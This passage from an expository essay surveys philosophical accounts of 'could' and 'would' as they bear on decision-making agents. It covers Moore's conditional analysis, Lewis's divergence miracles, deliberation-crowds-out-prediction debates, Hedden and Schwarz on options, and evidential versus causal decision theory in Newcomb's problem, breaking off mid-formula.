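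Other impossibilities do remove the label. Suppose a player wants to cover a board of 24 squares with 12 dominoes. If she colors the squares alternately gray and yellow, each domino must cover one square of each color, so a board with unequal numbers of gray and yellow squares can't be covered. She should stop looking, because this proof holds whatever she chooses, whereas the proof that she won't jump off the cliff depends on her choice. A search can't begin by excluding every action the agent won't take, because identifying those actions requires the result of the search.

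A label can also be wrong, as when a driver with an old map labels a town "reachable" although the only bridge to it has collapsed. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition she cannot drive there, because no way of turning the wheel would get her across. McCarthy separated the set of results an agent can achieve from the agent's knowledge of that set. A chess player might know from the newspaper that he can give checkmate in three moves, without having found the moves. Yudkowsky's account describes how an agent comes to believe it could do something, and McCarthy and Hayes's describes the fact that would make the belief correct.

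### Moore's conditional and a missed putt

Philosophers had long defended a similar idea. David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power to act or not act as the will determines, and that everyone has it who is not a prisoner in chains. G. E. Moore turned this into a definition in 1912. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, gives it in roughly this form:

S can do A if and only if, were S to choose to do A, S would do A.

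On this view, known as the conditional analysis, the walker can take her umbrella because she would take it if she chose to. She can't make it rain, because the sky would stay as it was even if she chose to change it. The analysis is consistent with determinism, because it may be true that she would take the umbrella if she chose to, even if earlier causes ensured that she would not choose to. Later philosophers mostly replaced "choose" with "try", partly because people do many things without choosing to first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) remarks that anyone who rejects the analysis still has to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

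J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, raised a famous difficulty using the example of a short putt he missed. He tried to hole it and failed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. But good golfers who miss an easy putt can usually hole such putts, and it seems natural to think he could have holed this one.

One reply distinguishes a general ability from a specific one. A tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is on the baseline with a racket and a ball. On this view, the golfer had the general ability to hole such putts, and the analysis correctly implies that he lacked the specific ability to hole this one. This reply saves the analysis by accepting that he could not have holed the putt, but a golfer who has just missed a putt is unlikely to agree.

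*Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) discusses another reply, from Daniel Dennett. If determinism is true and we consider only worlds exactly like ours just before the stroke, the ball misses in all of them. Dennett thought we should also consider worlds that differ very slightly, and in some of those the ball goes in. We already do this with machines when we say that a steamship traveling at 20 knots can do 25, even though it can do only 20 with its engines exactly as they are. Dennett's reply gives the answer most people want about the putt, but only once someone has decided how large the differences may be, because with a large enough difference in the stroke, a beginner could have holed it too.

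### People who cannot choose

In the opposite kind of counterexample, the conditional is true of someone who lacks the ability. Keith Lehrer described a man who is offered a bowl of red candy and has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because the candies remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since his arm works and the bowl is in front of him. But he can't choose to, so in the ordinary sense he can't take one. Similarly, a coma patient with healthy nerves and muscles would raise her arm if she tried, but she can't try.

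Roderick Chisholm, who raised much the same objection, proposed adding to the conditional a requirement that nothing at the time be causally sufficient for the person's *not* trying. This excludes the man with the aversion, but under determinism it also excludes everyone else who doesn't try. If the walker doesn't try to take her umbrella, something was causally sufficient for her not trying, so on his account she could not have taken it.

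Lehrer and Chisholm were attacking an analysis of human freedom, but their cases also bear on the definitions from computer science:

| Case | Ordinary judgment | Conditional analysis | Automata, with the outsider controlling the nerves | Search labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golfer misses an easy putt | could have holed it | could not | could | could, if his search labeled it |
| Man with the aversion | cannot take the candy | can | can | depends on whether his brain lists the action |
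| Patient in a coma | cannot raise her arm | can | can | no search, so no label |

Under the automaton definition, the golfer could have holed the putt, because some pattern of nerve signals would have sent the ball into the hole. But this also means that a complete beginner can hole any putt that is physically possible. If the outsider controls the golfer's decisions instead of his nerve signals, the golfer decides to putt, his imperfect brain and muscles carry out the decision, and the ball misses as before. The case then counts against this definition as well as Moore's.

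Moving the cut helps with the coma if the damage is in the parts of the brain that carry out decisions, since a decision sent to those parts would have no effect. It doesn't help with the candy, because the man's aversion stops him from ever making the decision, and the outsider supplies it.

Search labels give the right answer about the coma patient, but for a doubtful reason. A sleeping swimmer isn't running a search about swimming either, and people still say she can swim. Whether the man "could" take the candy depends on how the aversion works. His brain may list the action and reject it every time, or the action may never occur to him. McCarthy noticed that people often discard options with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest. If someone else mentions a discarded option, they may reply, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". Both halves make sense if "could" refers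 to the full list and "can't" to the options left after pruning.

How much these cases matter depends on the purpose of the definition. If we are deciding whether to blame the man, it matters a great deal that he can't bring himself to choose the candy. But if a program listing its options had to leave out every action that its own workings will stop it from choosing, its list would have only one entry. The wider definitions do little harm here, because an agent that lists an action it will always reject only wastes some computation. Listing an action that the agent would fail to carry out is more serious. If the walker's list includes "jump over the puddle" and the puddle is ten meters wide, she may choose it and land in the water.

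### Breaking a law of nature

Some philosophers argue that no definition of this kind can be right, because determinism leaves nobody able to do anything except what they do. The best-known version of this argument is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Suppose determinism is true and a judge has just put her hand down on her desk. Raising it would have required a different past or different laws, as would the walker's taking the umbrella she leaves at home. The argument assumes that nobody is ever able to do something that would have required either.

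David Lewis answered in 1981 that the premise runs together two abilities, as Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, explain:

- being able to break a law of nature;
- being able to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken.

The first would be an extraordinary power, like throwing a stone faster than light. Lewis held that the judge has only the second. He argued that if she had raised her hand, some small event beforehand would have violated a law of the actual world. For example, a nerve cell in her brain might have fired when the actual laws would have prevented it. Lewis called this event a divergence miracle. It would not have been an act of hers or the effect of one, and raising her hand would still have been an ordinary act.

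The answer relies on Lewis's view of similarity between worlds, on which a world with a small miracle just before the act is more like ours than a world with a different past. *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* agrees with him that free action in a deterministic world doesn't require an ability to perform miracles. But it argues that his view of laws prevents him from ruling out that people have this ability, and that a broadly conditional account of ability would fix the problem.

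In 1981, Lewis only assumed that the judge was able to raise her hand. In 2000, he outlined an account of ability and rejected the conditional analysis. A man with a stammer may be able to say "hello" and yet fail whenever he tries, because trying too hard brings on the stammer. In Lewis's alternative, someone is able to perform a basic action if and only if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", something that would cause the person not to perform the action and that would not go away if things were slightly different.

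On this account the walls of a prison are an obstacle. *Lewis's Nihil Obstat* points out that the past and the laws are not, because although together they prevent the judge from raising her hand, they don't do so robustly. The account can also explain why the man with the aversion seems different from the walker, even though both have something in their heads that prevents an action. A slightly worse forecast would have made the walker take her umbrella, but no change that small would get the man to take the candy. Lewis himself held that preferring not to do something is sometimes an obstacle and sometimes not.

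He also seems to have thought that the answer depends on the conversation. In an earlier paper he wrote that he can speak Finnish in the sense that an ape can't, because he has the right sort of larynx and nervous system, but not in the sense that would let him work as an interpreter in Helsinki. A programmer would still have to specify how much difference counts as "a little different", and which facts the conversation holds fixed.

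### The debate since Lewis

Philosophers have not settled on a replacement for Moore's definition. One group, the new dispositionalists, compares abilities to properties such as fragility. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it, so a simple conditional fails to define fragility too. The mistake may be using a simple conditional to define such properties, and having an ability may mean being disposed to succeed when one tries. Randolph Clarke objected that if something would stop me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then the action isn't up to me either, whatever dispositions I have. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, found that the approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

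Another group treats ability as a kind of possibility, so that someone can do A if A is compatible with the relevant facts about her and her surroundings. *Ability and Possibility* traces many of the problems with this view to its treatment of luck, since even an accidental success would show that the person had the ability. Anthony Kenny had earlier objected to the same view with an example about a deck of cards. A person drawing from a face-down deck can draw a card that is either red or black, but according to Kenny she can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Ordinary possibility doesn't work like this, because if "red or black" is possible, then at least one of the two colors is possible.

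*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) combines possibility with the conditional. It says that John can swim across the river if there is some "practically available" action such that, if he tried to do it, he would swim across. This allows for cases in which an agent does one thing by trying to do another, such as opening a safe by turning the dial to certain numbers. Kittle argues that Lehrer's objection still defeats this account. A programmer would most need to know what makes an action practically available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the account's defenders do not explain why taking a candy is practically available to most people but not to the man with the aversion.

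Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, reopened the question of luck with the example of Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Many philosophers would deny that she is able to hit it on her next throw, because she has no real control over where the dart lands. Mandelkern asks what the *chance* is that she will be able to hit it. The natural answer is 0.1%, but if ability required that much control, the answer should be zero, since we already know she lacks it. He concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, and that the probability that someone is able to do something equals the probability of the statement "if she tries, she will succeed". His evidence is mostly his own intuitions and some informal polling, but it favors a conditional analysis more complex than the simplest one.

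John Maier reverses the order of explanation by taking the options open to an agent at a given time as basic and defining general abilities as patterns of such options. This may be reasonable metaphysics, but it gives a programmer nothing to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the analysis of ability may still be in its early stages, given how different Lewis's late proposal was from anything before it.

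Each explanation of "could" in this section relies on "would". Moore's definition uses the word explicitly. Lewis's obstacles would still prevent an action if circumstances were slightly different, and the driver's map shows where each road would take her. McCarthy and Hayes come closest to avoiding the word, because they calculate the result from the equations of the altered system, but they had to decide which equations stay the same when the outsider takes over.

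That decision matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes only the closed box and finds the million. If we cut her wires at the moment of choice and have the outsider take both boxes, the million is already there, so by McCarthy and Hayes's definition she could have had $1,001,000. Anyone who thinks the prediction would have matched whatever she chose has to reject that conclusion.

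## "Could" as what the agent has not yet settled

On a second family of definitions, saying that the walker could take the umbrella or leave it means only that she is still deciding and has ruled out neither. These definitions don't refer to what would happen if she chose differently, so they seem to avoid the word "would", which the ability definitions relied on. They also fit easily with determinism, since she may not know what she will choose even if the choice is already fixed.

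The philosopher Isaac Levi held a strict version of this view. He argued that an action is not an option for an agent who is certain she won't perform it, even if she believes it is in her power and thinks it preferable. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz calls this restriction controversial but grants it for the sake of argument.

### Two ways to have a heart attack

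Yudkowsky warned in *Possibility and Could-ness* that this sense of "could" is easy to confuse with the "reachable" sense. He gave a pair of sentences:

- "I could have a heart attack at any time."
- "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to."

The first is true of most people and means only that the speaker gives a heart attack some probability. The second is false of nearly everyone, because it claims that some action of the speaker's would bring one on. The two senses can come apart in either direction:

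| | She has not ruled it out | She has ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Some action of hers leads to it | taking the umbrella, while she is undecided | jumping off a cliff |
| No action of hers leads to it | having a heart attack on the walk | walking to the Moon |

Yudkowsky thought people confuse the two because both usually hold during deliberation. Someone still weighing an action normally assigns at least a small probability to taking it, since otherwise she wouldn't bother. He also held that anyone who makes a decision must at first not know what she will decide.

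The heart attack example shows that the definition must cover only the agent's own acts. This is easy for a program, because its programmer has already specified which commands it can send. It is harder for a person, because it requires explaining why opening an umbrella is an act and sneezing isn't.

### A subroutine that announces the choice

An agent that already knew its choice would have nothing left to settle. But there is a short argument that no method can tell every agent its choice in advance. It has the same form as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. For an agent with two actions, A and B, it goes as follows:

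1. Suppose that a subroutine D takes the code of any agent, together with what the agent has observed, and always returns the action the agent will take.
2. Write an agent that runs D on its own code and observations.
3. If D returns A, this agent takes B. If D returns B, it takes A.
4. Whatever D returns about this agent is wrong, so D cannot exist.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, a LessWrong post from 2022, uses this argument to explain "could" as what an algorithm's inability to know its own choice feels like from the inside. The post also claims that the choice is unknowable from the outside, because nobody can find the output of an arbitrary algorithm without running it. Its author published it with a note saying they did not currently endorse it.

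A commenter on the post identifies the main gap. The proof concerns a single method that works for all algorithms, but people can work out what many particular algorithms will do. For example, a walker who takes her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% can read the forecast and know what she will do, and so can anyone else who knows her rule. The commenter also points out that an agent can keep itself from knowing its choice in advance by resolving to act against anything it proves about that choice. This rule belongs with the proof-based accounts of "would".

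The argument refutes only a predictor that always answers and is right about every agent that hears its forecast. It does not rule out a subroutine that sometimes gives no answer. An observer who keeps quiet can also predict even the contrary agent in step 3, by running D on it and forecasting the opposite of what D returns.

### A box with two lights

Philosophers have discussed the same puzzle with physical machines since the 1960s. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red one. The box flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green if they feed it "red". It is simple to build and deterministic. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position and motion of every particle and can calculate everything that follows. If this intelligence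 has to feed the box its prediction of which light will flash, the prediction will be wrong.

Let 0 stand for green and 1 for red. Let *p* be the prediction the box receives and *f*(*p*) be what it then does. The prediction is right when *f*(*p*) = *p*.

| Box | *f*(*p*) | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Flashes the opposite of the prediction | 1 − *p* | none |
| Flashes green whatever it hears | 0 | green |
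| Flashes whatever the prediction was | *p* | green or red |

The equation has no solution for the first box, and more knowledge or computing power won't produce one. The predictor would have to predict its own prediction, revise it accordingly, and so on without end. The difficulty disappears if the predictor doesn't reveal its prediction.

Ismael also explains why determinism doesn't guarantee such a predictor. Under Newton's laws, no list of past events fixes what happens next, because we can always add another body whose pull changes the result. The list fixes the future only together with the statement that nothing else exists, and a predictor inside the universe could collect facts forever without learning that. Relativity sets a similar limit, because nothing travels faster than light and so tomorrow's events depend partly on things whose effects can't have reached us today.

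The third box is the most useful for understanding decisions. If you ask a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be true. It can therefore choose any answer, and if the answers have effects, it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. Ismael argues that deciding is like this. People don't always do what they decide to do, but they can't be wrong when they answer "What will I decide?" by deciding. They can't just wait to find out instead, because they may then never make a decision.

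The physicist Seth Lloyd explained the feeling of freedom by arguing that people can't in general know their decisions beforehand without doing at least as much computation as deciding takes. Ismael finds this peculiar, since an agent with a fast and accurate simulation of her own deliberation could still read the result and do the opposite. This is a good objection, but it relies on what the agent *could* do after reading the result. If the simulation predicts that she will leave her umbrella at home and she does, she knew her choice in advance. Saying that she could have defied the prediction uses "could" in the sense of ability, so ignorance alone hasn't explained the word.

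### Betting on oneself

An agent who hasn't ruled out an action may still think it likely or unlikely. Philosophers disagree about whether she may give it a probability, such as 70%, while she is deliberating. Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis, that an agent doesn't give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among, from the strong thesis, that she doesn't give them any probability at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis, which goes by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

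Their case relies largely on bets. Theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the price she considers fair for a bet on it. If she thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200, her probability is 90/200, or 45%. Only the ratio matters, so she should also think 45 is a fair price for a bet that pays 100. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by 4 units of utility, and someone offers her a bet that she will order red.

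| Price | Prize if she orders red | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 2/3 | 2 | no |

The ratio is the same, but she accepts only the first bet. She can make herself win by ordering red, so she cares only whether the gain exceeds the 4 units she loses by giving up the white. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for her own order, and therefore no probability for it.

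Rabinowicz objects that the argument requires the diner to be certain she will order red once she has bet on it. Betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to perform it, and if she might order white after all, she could lose 10. But certainty is a probability of 1, which even the weak thesis forbids. One can weaken the argument by assuming only that the offer of the bet makes red more likely, in which case the bet can't measure the probability she had before the offer. But the weakened argument applies equally to her choice of wine next week, and Levi accepted that people have probabilities for their future choices.

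In Levi's own argument, the bet and the act become one decision. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 7 to the walker and taking it is worth 5. Someone then offers her a bet that pays 10 if she leaves it.

| | Bet costs 9 | Bet costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella, buy the bet | 8 | 7 |
| Leave the umbrella, refuse the bet | 7 | 7 |
| Take the umbrella, buy the bet | −4 | −5 |
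| Take the umbrella, refuse the bet | 5 | 5 |

At any price below 10, she does best by leaving the umbrella and buying the bet. At exactly 10, she breaks even on the bet if she leaves the umbrella. So her fair price is the full 10, and her betting rate is 1. If that rate is her probability, she is certain that she will leave the umbrella, and by the weak thesis taking it isn't an option. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so there is nothing left for "should" to rule out. Levi avoided this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

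According to Rabinowicz, this shows only that she would accept the bet in combination with the act. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but if he isn't sure that he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the walker controls both the bet and the umbrella, so she has no such doubt, and that someone who does have it isn't deliberating about the umbrella. He also clarified that an agent can coherently have probabilities for her options, but that they are useless to her in deliberation. His argument depends on treating a probability as a betting rate.

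That condition makes the slogan much weaker. A thermometer that heats the water will give a bad reading, but the water still had a temperature. Similarly, a bet that changes what the diner wants to order is a poor measure of how likely she was to order a given dish.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes Spohn's remark that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's control, and answers, "I don't." His reasons include the following:

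- A diner choosing a wine can judge that she is more likely to have red than to have red followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol.
- A professor is slowly deciding between two job offers when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. She naturally thinks she is now more likely to accept that offer, although she hasn't decided.
- A diner gives red wine a probability of 1/2 in the afternoon. At seven she starts to deliberate, and on the strong thesis the number has to vanish, although she has learned nothing about the wine.
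- A traveler choosing between Italy and Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he can't have a probability for picking Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either.

The last point causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks that the closed box is 99% likely to be full if she takes only that box, and 1% likely if she takes both. If *x* is her probability of taking only the closed box, her probability that it is full is 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*). If she thinks the box is 80% likely to be full, she is committed to *x* ≈ 0.81. The strong thesis therefore does not allow her any opinion about whether the box is full, even though the predictor has already filled it or left it empty.

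Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the two sides of this dispute disagree largely because they use different terms or different models of an agent. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, states the thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent can't rationally take into account evidence about what it is likely to do. A program can list its options without this dispute being settled, because it can include every action it hasn't ruled out, whether or not it assigns each one a probability.

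### The locked room

A woman sitting in a room is wondering whether to leave. She thinks the door is unlocked, but someone has locked it. (John Locke used a similar case in the seventeenth century.) She hasn't ruled out leaving, so by the epistemic definition she could leave. By the ability definitions she couldn't, because the door would stay shut however hard she pushed. If instead the door is unlocked and she is certain it is locked, the verdicts reverse.

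She has to deliberate from what she believes about the door, whether or not it is actually locked. If it is locked, listing "leave" as an option does little harm, because she will try the handle and find out. The opposite mistake may be worse, since a woman who is wrongly certain that the door is locked may never try it. But if there is a fire and investigators later ask whether she could have got out, they will examine the lock. The epistemic definition correctly describes the options she deliberates over, but it gives the wrong answer to the investigators' question.

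A story quoted in the 2022 LessWrong post helps show another problem with Levi's strict version. A student with an exam on Friday reasons that the result has been fixed since the beginning of time, so he may as well go to the beach. If this makes him certain that he will go, then by Levi's standard studying is no longer an option, and the beach is the best option because it is the only one left. By the ability definitions, studying is still an option, because he would study if he chose to.

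A defender of Levi can say that the student has no right to be certain. Even if he has gone to the beach before every exam for three years, his record only makes it very probable that he will go again. But if the standard for certainty is that high, an agent can rule out almost nothing. Few people are absolutely certain that they won't float up to the ceiling, yet a planner should not have to consider floating as an option.

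The room might also have a window that opens, but which the woman believes is painted shut. She would like to be outside. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes the general pattern, in which an agent believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and both B and C are better than A. Here A is staying, B is leaving by the door and C is leaving by the window. It seems wrong to tell her that she should use the window, since she has no idea that she can. But it also seems wrong to tell her to leave by the door, because that is impossible. A natural solution is to redescribe B as "try the door", which she can do whether or not it is locked.

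### Buying the losing ticket

How an agent's options are described matters even when she is right about what she can do. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a philosophy conference abstract, notes that theories of choice usually start from a well-defined list of options and that philosophers have written little about where the list comes from.

Suppose someone is about to buy a lottery ticket that will lose. Buying that ticket and buying a losing ticket are the same act. But if she puts "buy a losing ticket" on her list of options, its expected value is minus the price of the ticket, and she will refuse to play even if the odds are heavily in her favor.

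The reverse mistake can be fatal. In an example from Schwarz, you find a shrub with blueberries on it, but you suspect that they are poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose that eating a blueberry is worth 5, eating a tutsan berry −50 and eating nothing 0, and that you are 80% confident the berries are tutsan.

| Description of the same act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Eat a berry from this shrub | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−50) = −39 |
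| Eat a blueberry from this shrub | 5 |

You are able to eat a blueberry, because the berries are blueberries. But with the second description on your list, you will eat something you think is probably poison. Calculating expected utility doesn't reveal the error, because the formula gives a number to any statement. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the statement that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected utility even though nobody should try to bring it about now.

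Hedden sets three requirements for options. An agent must be able to do anything that counts as an option for her, she must believe that she can do it, and her beliefs and desires alone must determine what her options are. He tests these requirements on a hiker called Jane, whose case Schwarz quotes in a blog post. Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She can ford it, but she seriously doubts that she can. "Ford the creek" has the highest expected utility of the things she can do, because anyone who fords a creek gets across. Hedden holds that she ought not to ford it, given her doubts.

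He proposes that an agent's options are all and only the *decisions* she can make now. When Jane evaluates "decide to ford the creek", she has to consider the chance of being swept away. The woman in the locked room can decide to leave by the door, even though she can't leave. The proposal also allows for the effects of deciding itself, as when someone anxious about a choice makes it just to stop worrying.

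But something could also block a decision. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that two of Hedden's requirements together leave every agent with no options at all. For any decision you seem able to make, there could be someone with exactly your beliefs and desires, except that a demon is monitoring his brain and will stop him if he is about to make that decision. He isn't able to make it, so it isn't an option for him. Hedden requires that beliefs and desires alone determine the options, so it isn't an option for you either. The paper gives up this requirement, which means that an agent can be wrong about what her options are. Schwarz would rather exclude such cases by applying decision theory only where agents control their decisions, though he admits that this rules out possible counterexamples by stipulation.

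### The marksman and the robot

Schwarz has a more ordinary objection to listing decisions. He says the description of an option must include nothing the agent is unsure of, and must distinguish the act from every other act available to her. Sometimes no description is both vague enough to meet the first requirement and precise enough to meet the second.

His main example comes from Richard Jeffrey. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim for the wind and the quirks of his rifle, and in doing so selects one of thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. The description "decide to shoot at the target" fits too many of these combinations. A description of the exact forces would pick out one, but the marksman couldn't recognize it. Suppose someone offers him a prize for deciding on one precise combination. If that decision were on his list under that description, he would be irrational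 not to win the prize, but he clearly isn't irrational.

Jeffrey suggested representing an option by a set of probabilities. A robot that tries to move left might have the option "move left with a probability of 80%, stay put with a probability of 20%". Schwarz thinks there is something right about this, but asks where the robot gets the numbers. If it learns that the floor is slippery, the probabilities may change to 50% each. A programmer could write a formula for walls and slippery floors, but the robot should be able to discover for itself when a command is likely to fail.

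His solution is to give each of the robot's motor commands a bare label, such as X or Y, that describes nothing. The robot assigns probabilities to what will happen if it selects X, selects X, observes where it goes and revises the probabilities. Choosing X makes the robot certain of the label X and of nothing else about the world. The labels meet both requirements, since thousands of them can differ without implying anything about floors or walls. Schwarz extends the model to people by replacing motor commands with the internal states that control their behavior, whether or not they can describe those states. Ordinary decision tables can keep entries such as "eat a berry", because the extra detail seldom changes the recommendation.

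For a robot, this comes close to a computable definition of an option. Its engineers know which commands it can send, and the robot only has to leave open which one it will select. For people, Schwarz still needs to say which control states are available. He counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the person's beliefs and desires would lead to it. He leaves open whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation for someone with a severe fear of spiders, which is the same problem raised by the man who couldn't take the red candy.

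The labels also leave open what the attached probabilities mean. They might measure how likely a result is *given* that the agent selects X, or how likely it is on the supposition that she *were* to select X. Schwarz gives a formula for each and does not choose between them. The two will usually agree for the robot on a slippery floor, but in Newcomb's problem they lead to different choices.

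## "Would" as conditional probability or as the nearest possible world

A robot that records what happens after each of its commands can estimate how likely it is to end up on the left, given that it selects X. If numbers like this can replace "would", nobody needs a theory of counterfactuals in order to choose. Evidential decision theory makes this proposal. Instead of asking what would happen if it did A, the agent asks how likely each outcome is, given that it does A, and ranks its options by the formula

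EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O),

where the sum runs over the outcomes O. P(O | A) is a conditional probability: the probability of A and O together, divided by the probability of A.

For the umbrella, the formula gives the same numbers as the table, because carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather. In Newcomb's problem it favors taking only the closed box. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, does the calculation for an agent who is 99% confident in the predictor whichever option she takes. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the options come out as follows:

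- Only the closed box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

A program with a table of probabilities could compute this, and the formula doesn't contain "would" or any synonym. People who reject the formula think it computes the wrong thing. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives the example of a Rolex. Owning one is evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer. A defender can reply that a shopper already knows her bank balance, so her purchase tells her nothing new about her wealth. This reply seems to work for watches but not for Newcomb's problem, where the agent can't look inside the closed box before she chooses.

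### Dividing by zero

The conditional probability is undefined when the probability of A is zero, because the definition then divides by zero. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, so that taking the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker and leaving it is worth 4. If she is certain that she will leave it, the formula gives 4 for leaving it and no number for taking it. She has nothing to compare with the 4, so she leaves the umbrella at home, as she was certain she would. A program that can work out its own choice from its code has the same problem.

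Fusco notes that some treatments extend the definition to acts of probability zero. One way is to take conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from a ratio. The walker then has a probability conditional on taking the umbrella, but her other probabilities don't determine it, so someone still has to supply it.

The formula can also give the wrong answer when an action has a very small probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, so leaving the umbrella is the better choice, but the walker is 99.99% sure that she will take it. If she does leave it, it is almost certainly because her house is on fire and she forgot it. Leaving the umbrella is therefore strong evidence of a fire, and the formula ranks taking it higher. Making her occasionally act at random would add some ordinary cases of leaving it, but she would then sometimes do the wrong thing.

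### A proof about conditionals

One might hope that the statement "if I did A, O would result" simply has the probability P(O | A), so that the evidential formula already captures "would". David Lewis proved in 1976 that no statement can have this property in general. One version of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that the probability of "if A, then O" equals P(O | A), and that this stays true whatever the agent learns.
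2. If she learned that O is true, her P(O | A) would become 1, so she would give "if A, then O" a probability of 1. If she learned that O is false, she would give it 0.
3. Her present probability for it is the average of these two, weighted by how likely O is. That is 1 × P(O) + 0 × P(not O), which equals P(O).
4. So P(O | A) = P(O), and A is never evidence about O.

An ordinary die refutes step 4. The probability of a six is 1/6, but given that the number is even, it is 1/3.

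Shaffer uses Lewis's result to argue that nobody has a coherent way to assign probabilities to the counterfactuals an agent needs, and that programmers should look for alternatives to decision theory. Lewis's proof rules out only one way of finding the probability of a counterfactual, so it doesn't support a conclusion this broad. If we could say exactly when a counterfactual is true, its probability would be the probability that those conditions hold.

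### The butter and the match

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to state those conditions. Elementary logic counts "if A, then O" as true whenever A is false. If a piece of butter was eaten yesterday and had never been heated, that rule makes it true both that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F and that it would not have melted.

The obvious remedy is to add some facts and the laws of nature to the "if" part and see what follows. For example, a match may be dry and surrounded by oxygen but never struck. If we add the dryness, the oxygen and the law that dry matches light when struck in oxygen, we can conclude that the match would have lit if someone had struck it. But if we keep the oxygen and replace the dryness with the fact that the match did not light, the same law implies that the match would have been wet if someone had struck it.

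People prefer to conclude that the match would have lit if struck, so the rule should keep the fact that the match was dry and drop the fact that it didn't light. Goodman's rule was to keep only the facts that would still have been true if someone had struck the match. He saw that this was circular, because applying the rule to one counterfactual requires knowing whether another is true.

### Nearest worlds

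Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and Lewis in 1973 replaced the list of facts with a comparison between possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. For Lewis, "if A were true, O would be true" holds when O is true in all the nearest A-worlds, meaning the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single nearest A-world, but Lewis allowed ties. So for Lewis, if nobody tosses a coin, neither "if tossed, it would have landed heads" nor "if tossed, it would have landed tails" has to be true.

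The definition is only as clear as the word "similar". Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, but a world in which he pressed it and the wire failed seems much more like ours than a world in ruins. In 1979, Lewis replied with a ranking of what counts toward similarity, from most to least important:

1. avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
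2. maximizing the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly;
3. avoiding even small, local violations of law;
4. approximate similarity in particular facts, which counts for little or nothing.

As with the judge who could have raised her hand, one misfiring nerve cell is enough to change what Nixon does while leaving the earlier past the same as ours. Stopping the signal would take a second small miracle and still wouldn't restore a perfect match, because the click of the button, Nixon's memory and the warmth in the wire would remain. Removing every trace would take a large miracle, so in the nearest world the missiles fly. In general, the nearest world in which someone acts differently is just like ours until shortly before the act, then contains one small miracle, and afterward obeys our laws. Critics dispute whether the ranking guarantees this, but many decision theorists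 accept the result whatever they think of the ranking.

Kment argues that some later facts should also stay fixed. Suppose you decline to buy lottery ticket 17 and a random draw then picks 17. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought it. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might not have come up. Kment thinks the cases differ because your decision had no effect on the draw, whereas the choice of machine was one of its causes. On this view, the nearest worlds are those that match ours best in the facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect.

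Lewis's ranking is defined without the word "would", so it avoids Goodman's circle. But Lewis chose it because it gave the answers people already accepted about cases like Nixon's. It also compares entire histories of the universe, so it is far from a usable program.

### Exactly $1,000 more

Allan Gibbard and William Harper built this "would" into a decision rule in 1978. If A □→ O abbreviates "if I did A, O would result", their formula is

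EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O).

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor filled the closed box or left it empty yesterday. The nearest worlds in which the agent chooses differently have the same yesterday, so the box would have had the same contents. If *p* is her probability that it is full, the formula gives

- *p* × 1,000,000 for taking only the closed box;
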